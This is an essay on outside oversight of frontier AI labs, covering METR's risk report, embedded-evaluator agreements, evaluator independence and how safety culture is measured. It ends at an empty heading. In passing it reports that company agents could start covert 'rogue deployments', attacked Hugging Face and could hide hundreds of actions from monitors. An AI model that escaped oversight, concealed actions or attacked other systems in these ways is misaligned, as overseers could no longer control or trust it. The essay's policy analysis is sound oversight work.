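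For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, its internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

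The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which required METR to submit its evaluation reports for approval.

METR was unusually frank about the arrangement's weaknesses. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not tell the public. Companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A reader commented under the summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more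 than the company needs the evaluation." METR said that it depends on good working relationships with developers and that this had affected its choices.

The silent exit seems to me the most serious of these weaknesses, because it could bias the whole report.

If five companies took part and one left because its private report was alarming, the public report would cover only the four safer companies, and readers would overestimate the industry's safety. There is no evidence that any company left, but under these terms there would be none even if one had.

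METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026, and it now lists a second risk assessment exercise, dated August to October. During the same period, METR was also reviewing Anthropic's August risk report and published reviews of two of its sections on 20 October and 5 November.

In these reviews, METR judges a company's argument about its own risks. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI models automating research. METR then updated the review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make. So METR could publish an unwelcome finding even before it had employee-like access. But Anthropic's report relied partly on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave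 that evidence out.

### What the new agreements allow

On 14 October 2026 METR published a proposal for how developers should work with it. According to NDTV, METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, evaluators would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. METR wanted to study misbehaviour by a company's agents, the safeguards against it, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

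The next day, Anthropic announced its agreement with METR as the top tier of a three-tier system. OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of them in detail, and Apollo has published many of its own terms. In the table, "Unclear" means that the announcements, as reported, don't specify the term.

| Agreement | Scope | Contact with staff | Duration | Redaction and publication |
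|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR (top tier) | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, with three exceptions | Unclear; six METR staff | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can dispute them publicly |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information than the lowest tier | Unclear | Unclear | No approval needed; evaluators can dispute redactions publicly |
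| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Narrow reviews, such as one chapter of a risk report | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic must approve publication |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four claims about subversion | Pre-approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Four months; six Apollo staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
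| OpenAI and METR | Misalignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Researchers whom OpenAI approves, according to Mother Jones | Six weeks from early December | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
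| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by studying the models' inner workings | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Unclear | Goodfire will publish some findings |

METR can look at incidents and practices across Anthropic, while its first study at OpenAI covers a single training run. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the public would learn much less from a clean report on it than from a clean report on Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the study would be "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two studies OpenAI announced also leave out METR's question about how much AI is speeding up research.

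METR has already published findings on this question at Anthropic. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field responded by calling for new regulation. A public test score could hardly have shown this, because the evidence is in how the company works.

Even at Anthropic, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, also lists these as the categories that Anthropic can redact. There are obvious reasons to protect customers and legal advice, but architecture is a harder case because it can affect safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitors that read the chain of thought would catch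 less, and METR might be unable to explain why.

### Is this "employee-like" access?

Transluce writes that its access under its agreement with OpenAI is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many old transcripts and safety case documents. That is more than outside evaluators usually get. But Transluce has to ask OpenAI for anything more, while an employee doing the same work could presumably look for other tests that seemed relevant.

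Apollo's access to OpenAI's employees is also limited. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation with them. Someone who wanted to report that managers were ignoring a broken monitor would probably be reluctant to do so with OpenAI involved. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This helps when the assessor knows whom to ask for, but not when a worried employee wants to stay anonymous.

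Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied to critics that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Both sides can be right, because an assessor may have deep access to one training run and none to the rest of the company. But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and judging by the terms that Apollo and Transluce have published, OpenAI hasn't yet provided it.

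OpenAI may still have kept a different promise, its commitment under the White House accord, which requires only an outside check of the company's controls. ITPro reported that OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the agreements met the requirement. He was glad the agreements existed and thought the assessors were good choices. But he noted that OpenAI had cited the accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge, and he took this as a sign that the company was retreating from that pledge.

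Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what outsiders investigate. This is too strict if it rules out any approval at all, since a company has to screen people before giving them access to unreleased models. The objection is stronger against OpenAI's power to refuse further access. As a partial remedy, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers would at least know if OpenAI had refused to show it the tests that mattered most.

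### Who controls the findings

Developers have good reasons to want some control over publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV, quotes a source who said that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. The central difficulty, as another source described it, is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to how dangerous its model is.

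The companies also worry that embedded staff could take what they learn to a rival. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing infrastructure. It believes they got no sensitive information in either incident, but it now has far more to protect.

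Some redactions are reasonable, but much depends on how the agreement defines them. Anthropic's categories are narrow and fixed in advance, so METR can say publicly that a particular redaction didn't fit them. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce covers intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe almost anything Transluce learns on site. It would be hard to show that OpenAI had misused a right that broad. Transluce can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the full version.

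The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem. Suppose Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work well on released models but miss deception in a stronger model that only employees use. Transluce could publish the first result but could report the second only to the committee. Developers often run their most capable models internally before release, so the ban keeps the public from seeing the results that outsiders are least likely to get any other way.

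Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can look for the gap in the logs or, if it can't get them, ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is a sensible protection against rumours, but it works much better when Apollo has the logs, because otherwise OpenAI can keep an accurate account out of the report by declining to confirm it.

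Publication can also come too soon. If METR had published details of how agents could hide hundreds of actions while OpenAI was still fixing the flaw, it would have helped anyone who wanted to exploit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A similar practice is well tested in software security. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. Without a deadline, a developer could delay an embarrassing report indefinitely by saying that it was still working on the problem.

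OpenAI's terms have already improved in one respect. CNA reports that after the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from their public summary. Apollo and Transluce can say how redactions affected their conclusions.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they hurt the public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison works fairly well for access, because resident examiners and METR's staff both work on site long enough to learn how the institution operates, and both can follow up on things a visitor would miss.

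METR lacks the legal powers that American bank regulators have. Examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. The regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it, or remove its executives. Anthropic was never required to give METR access, and if Anthropic refused to show it a training record, METR could only say so in its report.

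METR's advantage over bank examiners is that it can tell the public what it finds. Bank examination reports are confidential, partly because a bad one could start a run on the bank. Legal powers also don't guarantee that supervisors will act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had found many of the problems, but their superiors had not made the bank fix them in time.

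Size is another difference. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expected six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with an employee's volume of reading.

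METR's staff can't check everything, as Krell says. But six people working full-time for a year would spend more than 70 times as many days on site as the three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and those three still established the scale of the failure. METR's team could reasonably examine a few important claims closely. It couldn't vouch for the whole company, and Anthropic shouldn't present the team's findings as if it had.

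### Google, Meta and xAI

The embedded agreements in the table all involve Anthropic or OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord and so promised to use an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord doesn't require employee-like access.

Google and Meta shared internal models and non-public information for the Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Featured Research* lists both, along with Amazon, among the companies that have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments. Meta has also used a second evaluator, Apollo Research, whose *Scheming research* lists a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark model. These exercises are evidence that both companies can share sensitive information with outsiders when they choose to.

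There is less evidence for xAI. METR says the company has provided access and tokens (free use of its models), but doesn't name it as a partner in the pilot assessments, and xAI wasn't one of the four companies in the Frontier Risk Report. Free use of a model lets METR measure the model's capabilities, but not see whether xAI's staff run a stronger model internally or whether anyone is monitoring it.

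## Can an evaluator chosen or paid by the developer be independent?

An evaluator with all the access it needs may still have a reason to report few problems. A developer that picks and pays its evaluator can pick another one next year, and both of them know it. Even without lying, the evaluator can go easy on the developer by skipping a test, accepting an explanation it would normally have checked, or describing a serious weakness as moderate.

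Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $500,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for four more years. If a harsh report carries a 50% chance of losing the contract, writing one costs the firm $1 million on average. If a soft report has only a one-in-50 chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the firm more than $50 million to make the soft report less profitable than the harsh one. If a second auditor rechecked one report in five and reliably caught the soft ones, that threshold would fall to $5 million.

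An evaluator can depend on a developer in four ways:

- Fees: the evaluator needs the developer's money.
- Selection: the developer decides who does the next assessment, even if somebody else pays for it.
- Access: the developer can answer fewer questions, or decline to take part next time.
- Staff: the people doing the work own shares in the developer, or hope to get a job there.

An evaluator can be free of one of these pressures and still be subject to another. METR charges developers nothing, yet it has said that its need for good relationships with them affected its Frontier Risk Report. The FRONTIER Act would forbid basing an auditor's pay on the result of the audit, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year would still have a reason to write a report the client likes.

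### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on fees and selection comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while an audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 to do properly. Many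 auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system and left the rest to hire their own auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
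- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles from boilers, 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the colleges'. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

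Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the share of readings they reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at the plants assigned to them than at plants under the old system. Because the same firms reported differently when a different party chose and paid them, the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the scheme.

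Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's. A few very dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Water pollution fell the most, and nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest audits probably had more effect on the worst polluters because the regulator was more likely to act against them. It seldom imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, it threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases.

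The experiment can't show which part of the treatment caused the effect, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus for accuracy began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who wasn't rechecked could take the higher fee and still invent the numbers, and if companies chose their own auditors, a lenient one would still be the most attractive to hire. So the results don't support a reform that only moves the fees into a common fund and still lets each company choose its auditor.

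### Enron, and inspectors for the auditors

Financial auditing has a longer record. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

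Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. Andersen collapsed within a year of the scandal. But the job of confronting Enron fell to the Houston partners who ran the account, and they depended on Enron much more than the firm as a whole did.

At the time, the big accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls. Deloitte passed Andersen in a review published within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. In 2002, Congress replaced this arrangement with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose inspectors check the auditors of listed companies. The law also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors, but the company still pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues note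 that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

The Board's inspectors still find a lot of poor work. They concluded that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest American firms, the figure fell from 26% to 20%. These figures don't mean that the accounts were wrong, and they overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors choose many of the riskier ones. They do show that ending the worst conflicts of interest hasn't made auditors thorough. The public at least has a figure for audits, whereas nobody can say how often AI evaluators have reached conclusions without enough evidence.

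### The certifier and the breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier chosen and paid by PIP, approved the company's quality system for more than a decade. The certifier announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. Officials from the French medical regulator found it in 2010, after surgeons reported that unusually many implants were rupturing. By then roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

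TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too, and French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, although it had to act if it saw evidence of a defect. EU law now requires surprise visits at least once every five years.

Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland was lenient with PIP to keep the contract. An unpaid certifier that reviewed the same documents and announced its visits might well have missed the silicone too. Koivula and Tlaie cite the TÜV associations, which began inspecting steam boilers in the 1860s, as a model for AI. The PIP case suggests that an AI version should at least let assessors choose which models and logs to inspect, without giving notice.

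### Who pays AI evaluators

METR has gone further than most to avoid depending on developers for money. It has accepted no payment or donations from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, including about $17 million announced in METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a little from advising the European AI Office.

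METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR would take donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by or at the direction of a frontier company's employee.

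AVERI launched with donations from current and former employees of those companies, though not from executives. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried", but current employees usually also hold shares that could lose value after a harsh audit. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, would gain if audits became common. Brundage says that no single donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding.

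Developers also provide non-cash support. METR uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI credits for using their models. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and it would be odd for the developer to charge for that. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, which makes them closer to a grant. Several companies supply METR, so no single one could cut off all its free tokens, but publishing the value of each company's contribution would let readers judge how much METR depends on it.

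Funding disclosure has to come early to be useful. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reported that Epoch AI, the nonprofit behind the mathematics test FrontierMath, was criticized for disclosing OpenAI's funding late. The delay gave readers reason to wonder what else they didn't know. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's high score on the test was legitimate, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more.

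Accenture has a more obvious conflict. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its embedded evaluation, and that the two already run a joint business group. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, so it may well meet that condition. But a damning report could hurt sales at their joint business, much as Andersen could have lost consulting work by issuing a damning audit. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding are unsettled, and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

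### Donors, shares and future jobs

Donations can also create bias. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have given a lot of money to preventing AI catastrophes. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes the same complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that wants evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce, and that the head of another group, Guidelight, had worked for both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy. METR lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters.

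Depending on fees gives an evaluator an incentive to find few problems, while depending on donors who fear AI may create the opposite incentive. METR's record doesn't fit neatly with that second incentive, since METR concluded in June that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's most serious threshold for self-improvement. Donors' interests are also mixed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic.

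The shared donors may be a bigger problem than any one donor's views. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supports AVERI and gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main backers of FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit. The last two funders also support METR. These groups' judgements of a developer are therefore not fully independent of one another, and the groups could all run short of money if one or two funders lost interest.

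Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of specialists, and developers pay much more. Fortune notes that people with the right skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Someone who hopes for such an offer may hesitate to embarrass a future employer. People who leave a developer to join an evaluator bring shares with them and may be unable to sell them. Barnes wrote that OpenAI let her sell her shares only occasionally and did not allow her to donate them, so in 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI equity, which left her with a much smaller personal stake.

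But evaluators can also benefit from former colleagues inside a company. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Both had worked for evaluators, Balesni at Apollo Research and Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Whatever the reason for the firings, Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and an evaluator can lose its best sources that way even if its contract hasn't changed.

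### What each remedy would cost

| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Fees, and selection if the fund also picks the evaluator | About $10–50 million a year for each large developer | A company can stop contributing unless the law makes it pay |
| Assignment by a regulator | Selection | Officials to run it, and time for evaluators to learn each company | There are few qualified evaluators to choose from |
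| Rotation | Long relationships with one client | Each new team has to start again | The new evaluator also wants a next client |
| Random re-audits | All four, by making soft reports riskier | A second team with access to secrets | Two teams must be able to check the same facts |

Koivula and Tlaie proposed the pooled fund. Each large developer would contribute around 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators. Five companies would provide between $50 million and $250 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even a high-assurance audit would cost several million dollars a year, so the fund could afford one for every company. It would be harder to keep the companies contributing. In Gujarat, the researchers provided the money, so no plant could threaten to withdraw its share. In the United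 States, the law requires listed companies to fund the accounting oversight board whether or not they like its inspectors.

If a regulator assigned evaluators, a developer couldn't drop one for writing a harsh report. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while a regulator choosing an evaluator for a frontier developer might have three or four serious candidates. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client takes a long time to understand, as an AI developer surely does.

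Rotating evaluators looks weak by itself. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when auditors were falsifying 29% of readings. The limit didn't stop them because a firm known for leniency could always find another plant to audit. Koivula and Tlaie propose rotation alongside the fund, which makes more sense because the fund would choose the next evaluator.

Random re-audits seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. A second team could check a fifth of the first team's factual findings, such as whether a monitor was running on certain days, against the original logs. This would work much better for checking whether a developer followed its norms than whether those norms are adequate. It would be hard to find a second team with no ties to the first. The UK AI Security Institute, an obvious choice to recheck METR's work, is one of METR's funders. Ryan Greenblatt, who represented Redwood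 Research in the Hugging Face investigation, was on METR's staff list by November.

Evaluators can reply that their reputations already keep them honest. METR has little to offer except its credibility, and it has published findings that Anthropic would not have welcomed. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation is a stronger check in a market with only a few auditors, and found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they add that in the United States, having a few dominant firms has not been enough to keep reporting reliable without oversight. They cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

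Reputation also keeps evaluators careful only if their mistakes come to light. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a factory's pollution in a river. But if an AI evaluator overlooks a gap in a developer's monitoring, the mistake may never come to light, because the developer holds the logs and has no reason to publicise the gap.

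## Can safety culture be measured from outside?

Employees often know about a gap in a developer's monitoring before any evaluator finds it. The company's safety culture largely determines whether they report it and whether managers will delay a release to fix it. California alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth before safety. To test a claim like that, outsiders need a way to measure culture that doesn't rely on the company's own assessment.

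### From Chernobyl to the questionnaire

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster and defined it in *Safety Culture* (1991), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a good culture, safety issues have priority over everything else and receive "the attention warranted by their significance". The group expected every organisation that read its description to reply, "But this is what we do already".

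The group therefore looked for evidence beyond such assurances. Inspectors can observe attitudes only through their effects on what people do. The group suggested asking whether staff follow a procedure even when they know a quicker way, and how thoroughly a plant reviews its own mishaps. It also warned managers against punishing errors so harshly that staff would hide them.

Psychologists were already measuring safety climate, a narrower concept that covers employees' perceptions of how much safety really counts where they work. In 1980 the Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar tested a 40-item questionnaire in 20 industrial companies. Employees of the same company tended to agree, and inspectors tended to consider the safety programmes of higher-scoring companies more effective. Workers' views of management's attitude to safety were one of the two most important factors.

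Researchers now combine questionnaires with three other kinds of evidence. Interviews can explain a bad score, but what they reveal depends heavily on whom the interviewer gets to meet. Observers can watch people work, though people may be more careful when watched. Records can show which problems staff reported and what managers did about them, but not problems nobody dared to report.

Observing people at work can reveal safety problems that a visitor who read only the rulebooks would miss. Zohar (2016), in *Measuring and Improving Safety Climate in Different Industries*, cites a study of 413 work groups in dangerous jobs. Only 66% of the behaviour that researchers observed was safe by the companies' own rules, and only 19% of daily discussions were safety-oriented.

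### What a survey of nuclear plants found

The best test of whether safety culture scores match actual safety performance comes from American nuclear power, because the plants already report a lot of performance data. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) used a survey from the summer of 2010 that covered 63 sites, or 97% of the country's operating plants. It drew usable answers from 2,876 people, an average of 46 per site. Respondents rated statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale from 1 to 7.

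The researchers compared each site's average score with records kept by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and by the industry's own institute. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance problems fell in perfect step as the culture score rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship. These are some of the results:

| Performance measure | Same year (2010) | Following year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
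| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Staff complaints to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

The researchers compared the overall score with eleven measures in each of two years. Thirteen of the 22 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one, so the survey did detect something real. But it was a weak guide to any single plant. A prediction that a plant with a below-average culture score would have more unplanned shutdowns than average the next year would have been right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This estimate assumes that both measures followed a bell curve, which is only roughly true.

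Some questions were much more closely related to plant performance than others. Plants where staff saw less of a "questioning attitude", meaning a readiness to notice and report problems, had more complaints to the regulator in both years. Statements about the respondent's own duty, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", were almost useless, because people gave themselves an average of 6.54 out of 7 and the answers had little connection with how the plant performed. An AI developer that asked its engineers whether they personally cared about safety would probably get a similar score and learn just as little.

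Morrow and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. They ran the survey only once, so it can't show that culture caused the results. Nobody has established a score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. Fewer than half of those invited responded, and those who didn't may have had different views. The survey also depended on access, because the plants supplied staff lists and senior managers were asked to encourage people to take part.

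The study would be hard to repeat in AI. With 63 plants, a correlation needs to be only about 0.25 to be statistically significant, but with five frontier developers it would have to be about 0.88. Researchers could instead compare teams inside one company, which might give them 50 or 60 groups. They would then need records of how well each team had followed the company's safety norms, and for most developers only the company has those records.

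### Accidents also change the answers

A poor safety culture may lead to accidents, but accidents also lead people to give their employer worse scores. In *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), Beus, Payne and colleagues separated the two effects by grouping studies according to which they measured first. The average correlation was −0.24 in 11 studies that measured a group's safety climate before counting injuries, and −0.29 in 10 studies that counted earlier injuries and then measured the climate. The researchers call the difference very small and conclude that climate and injuries probably influence each other.

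In August 2026, OpenAI's employees had just learned that the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A low score on a staff survey of safety culture that month might have reflected the incident as much as the culture that came before it. A survey from June, before the news, would have been far more informative.

The results of a safety climate survey wouldn't stay useful for long. Beus and colleagues found that climate scores predicted injuries less well as more time passed after the survey. New managers or procedures can change a workplace within months, and AI developers change faster than most.

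Some questionnaires ask how dangerous the job is, which makes the link with injuries look stronger than it should, since an offshore driller will report more danger than a clerk however good the employer is. The most reliable predictor of later injuries was whether workers believed that management was committed to safety (−0.30). But Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, wrote that their colleagues had struggled for 25 years to demonstrate actual links between climate and safety performance. The later nuclear study is better evidence than they had, but its correlations are also modest.

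### The wrong number at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. People at the refinery had recently been proud of its injury rate, which in 2004 was the lowest in its history, although three workers died there that year.

Injury rates mostly measure falls, cuts and similar accidents to individuals. Engineers call preventing these accidents personal safety, and preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks process safety. A refinery can do well at one and badly at the other, because handrails and safety boots don't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, investigated BP's refineries and, as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal, concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance".

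Baker's panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) also warned that a long time without an accident can make people complacent, until they "forget to be afraid".

AI developers could easily make BP's mistake. Their models' refusals of harmful requests, like injuries, are easy to count. A company could halve the number of rude or dangerous answers that customers receive while its monitoring of internal agents gets worse. The lower count would be accurate, but it wouldn't measure the risk from those agents.

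Asking workers had given a better warning. The consultancy Telos surveyed more than a thousand people at Texas City in late 2004 and interviewed over a hundred. Two months before the explosion, it reported that it had never seen a site where the thought "I could die today" was so real for so many hourly workers. BP's local managers had the measurement they needed, but outsiders learned of it only when investigators obtained the report after the explosion.

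BP formed and paid for Baker's panel on the urgent recommendation of the US Chemical Safety Board, which specified that the panel should have full access to data, corporate records and interviews with employees. So a company can pay for a harsh review of its own culture, at least after 15 people have died and when a public body sets the terms. The panel's culture questionnaire has been public since then, but few organisations had used it two years later, according to a survey of 384 process-safety specialists in *The impact of the BP baker report*.

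### What Boeing's managers believed

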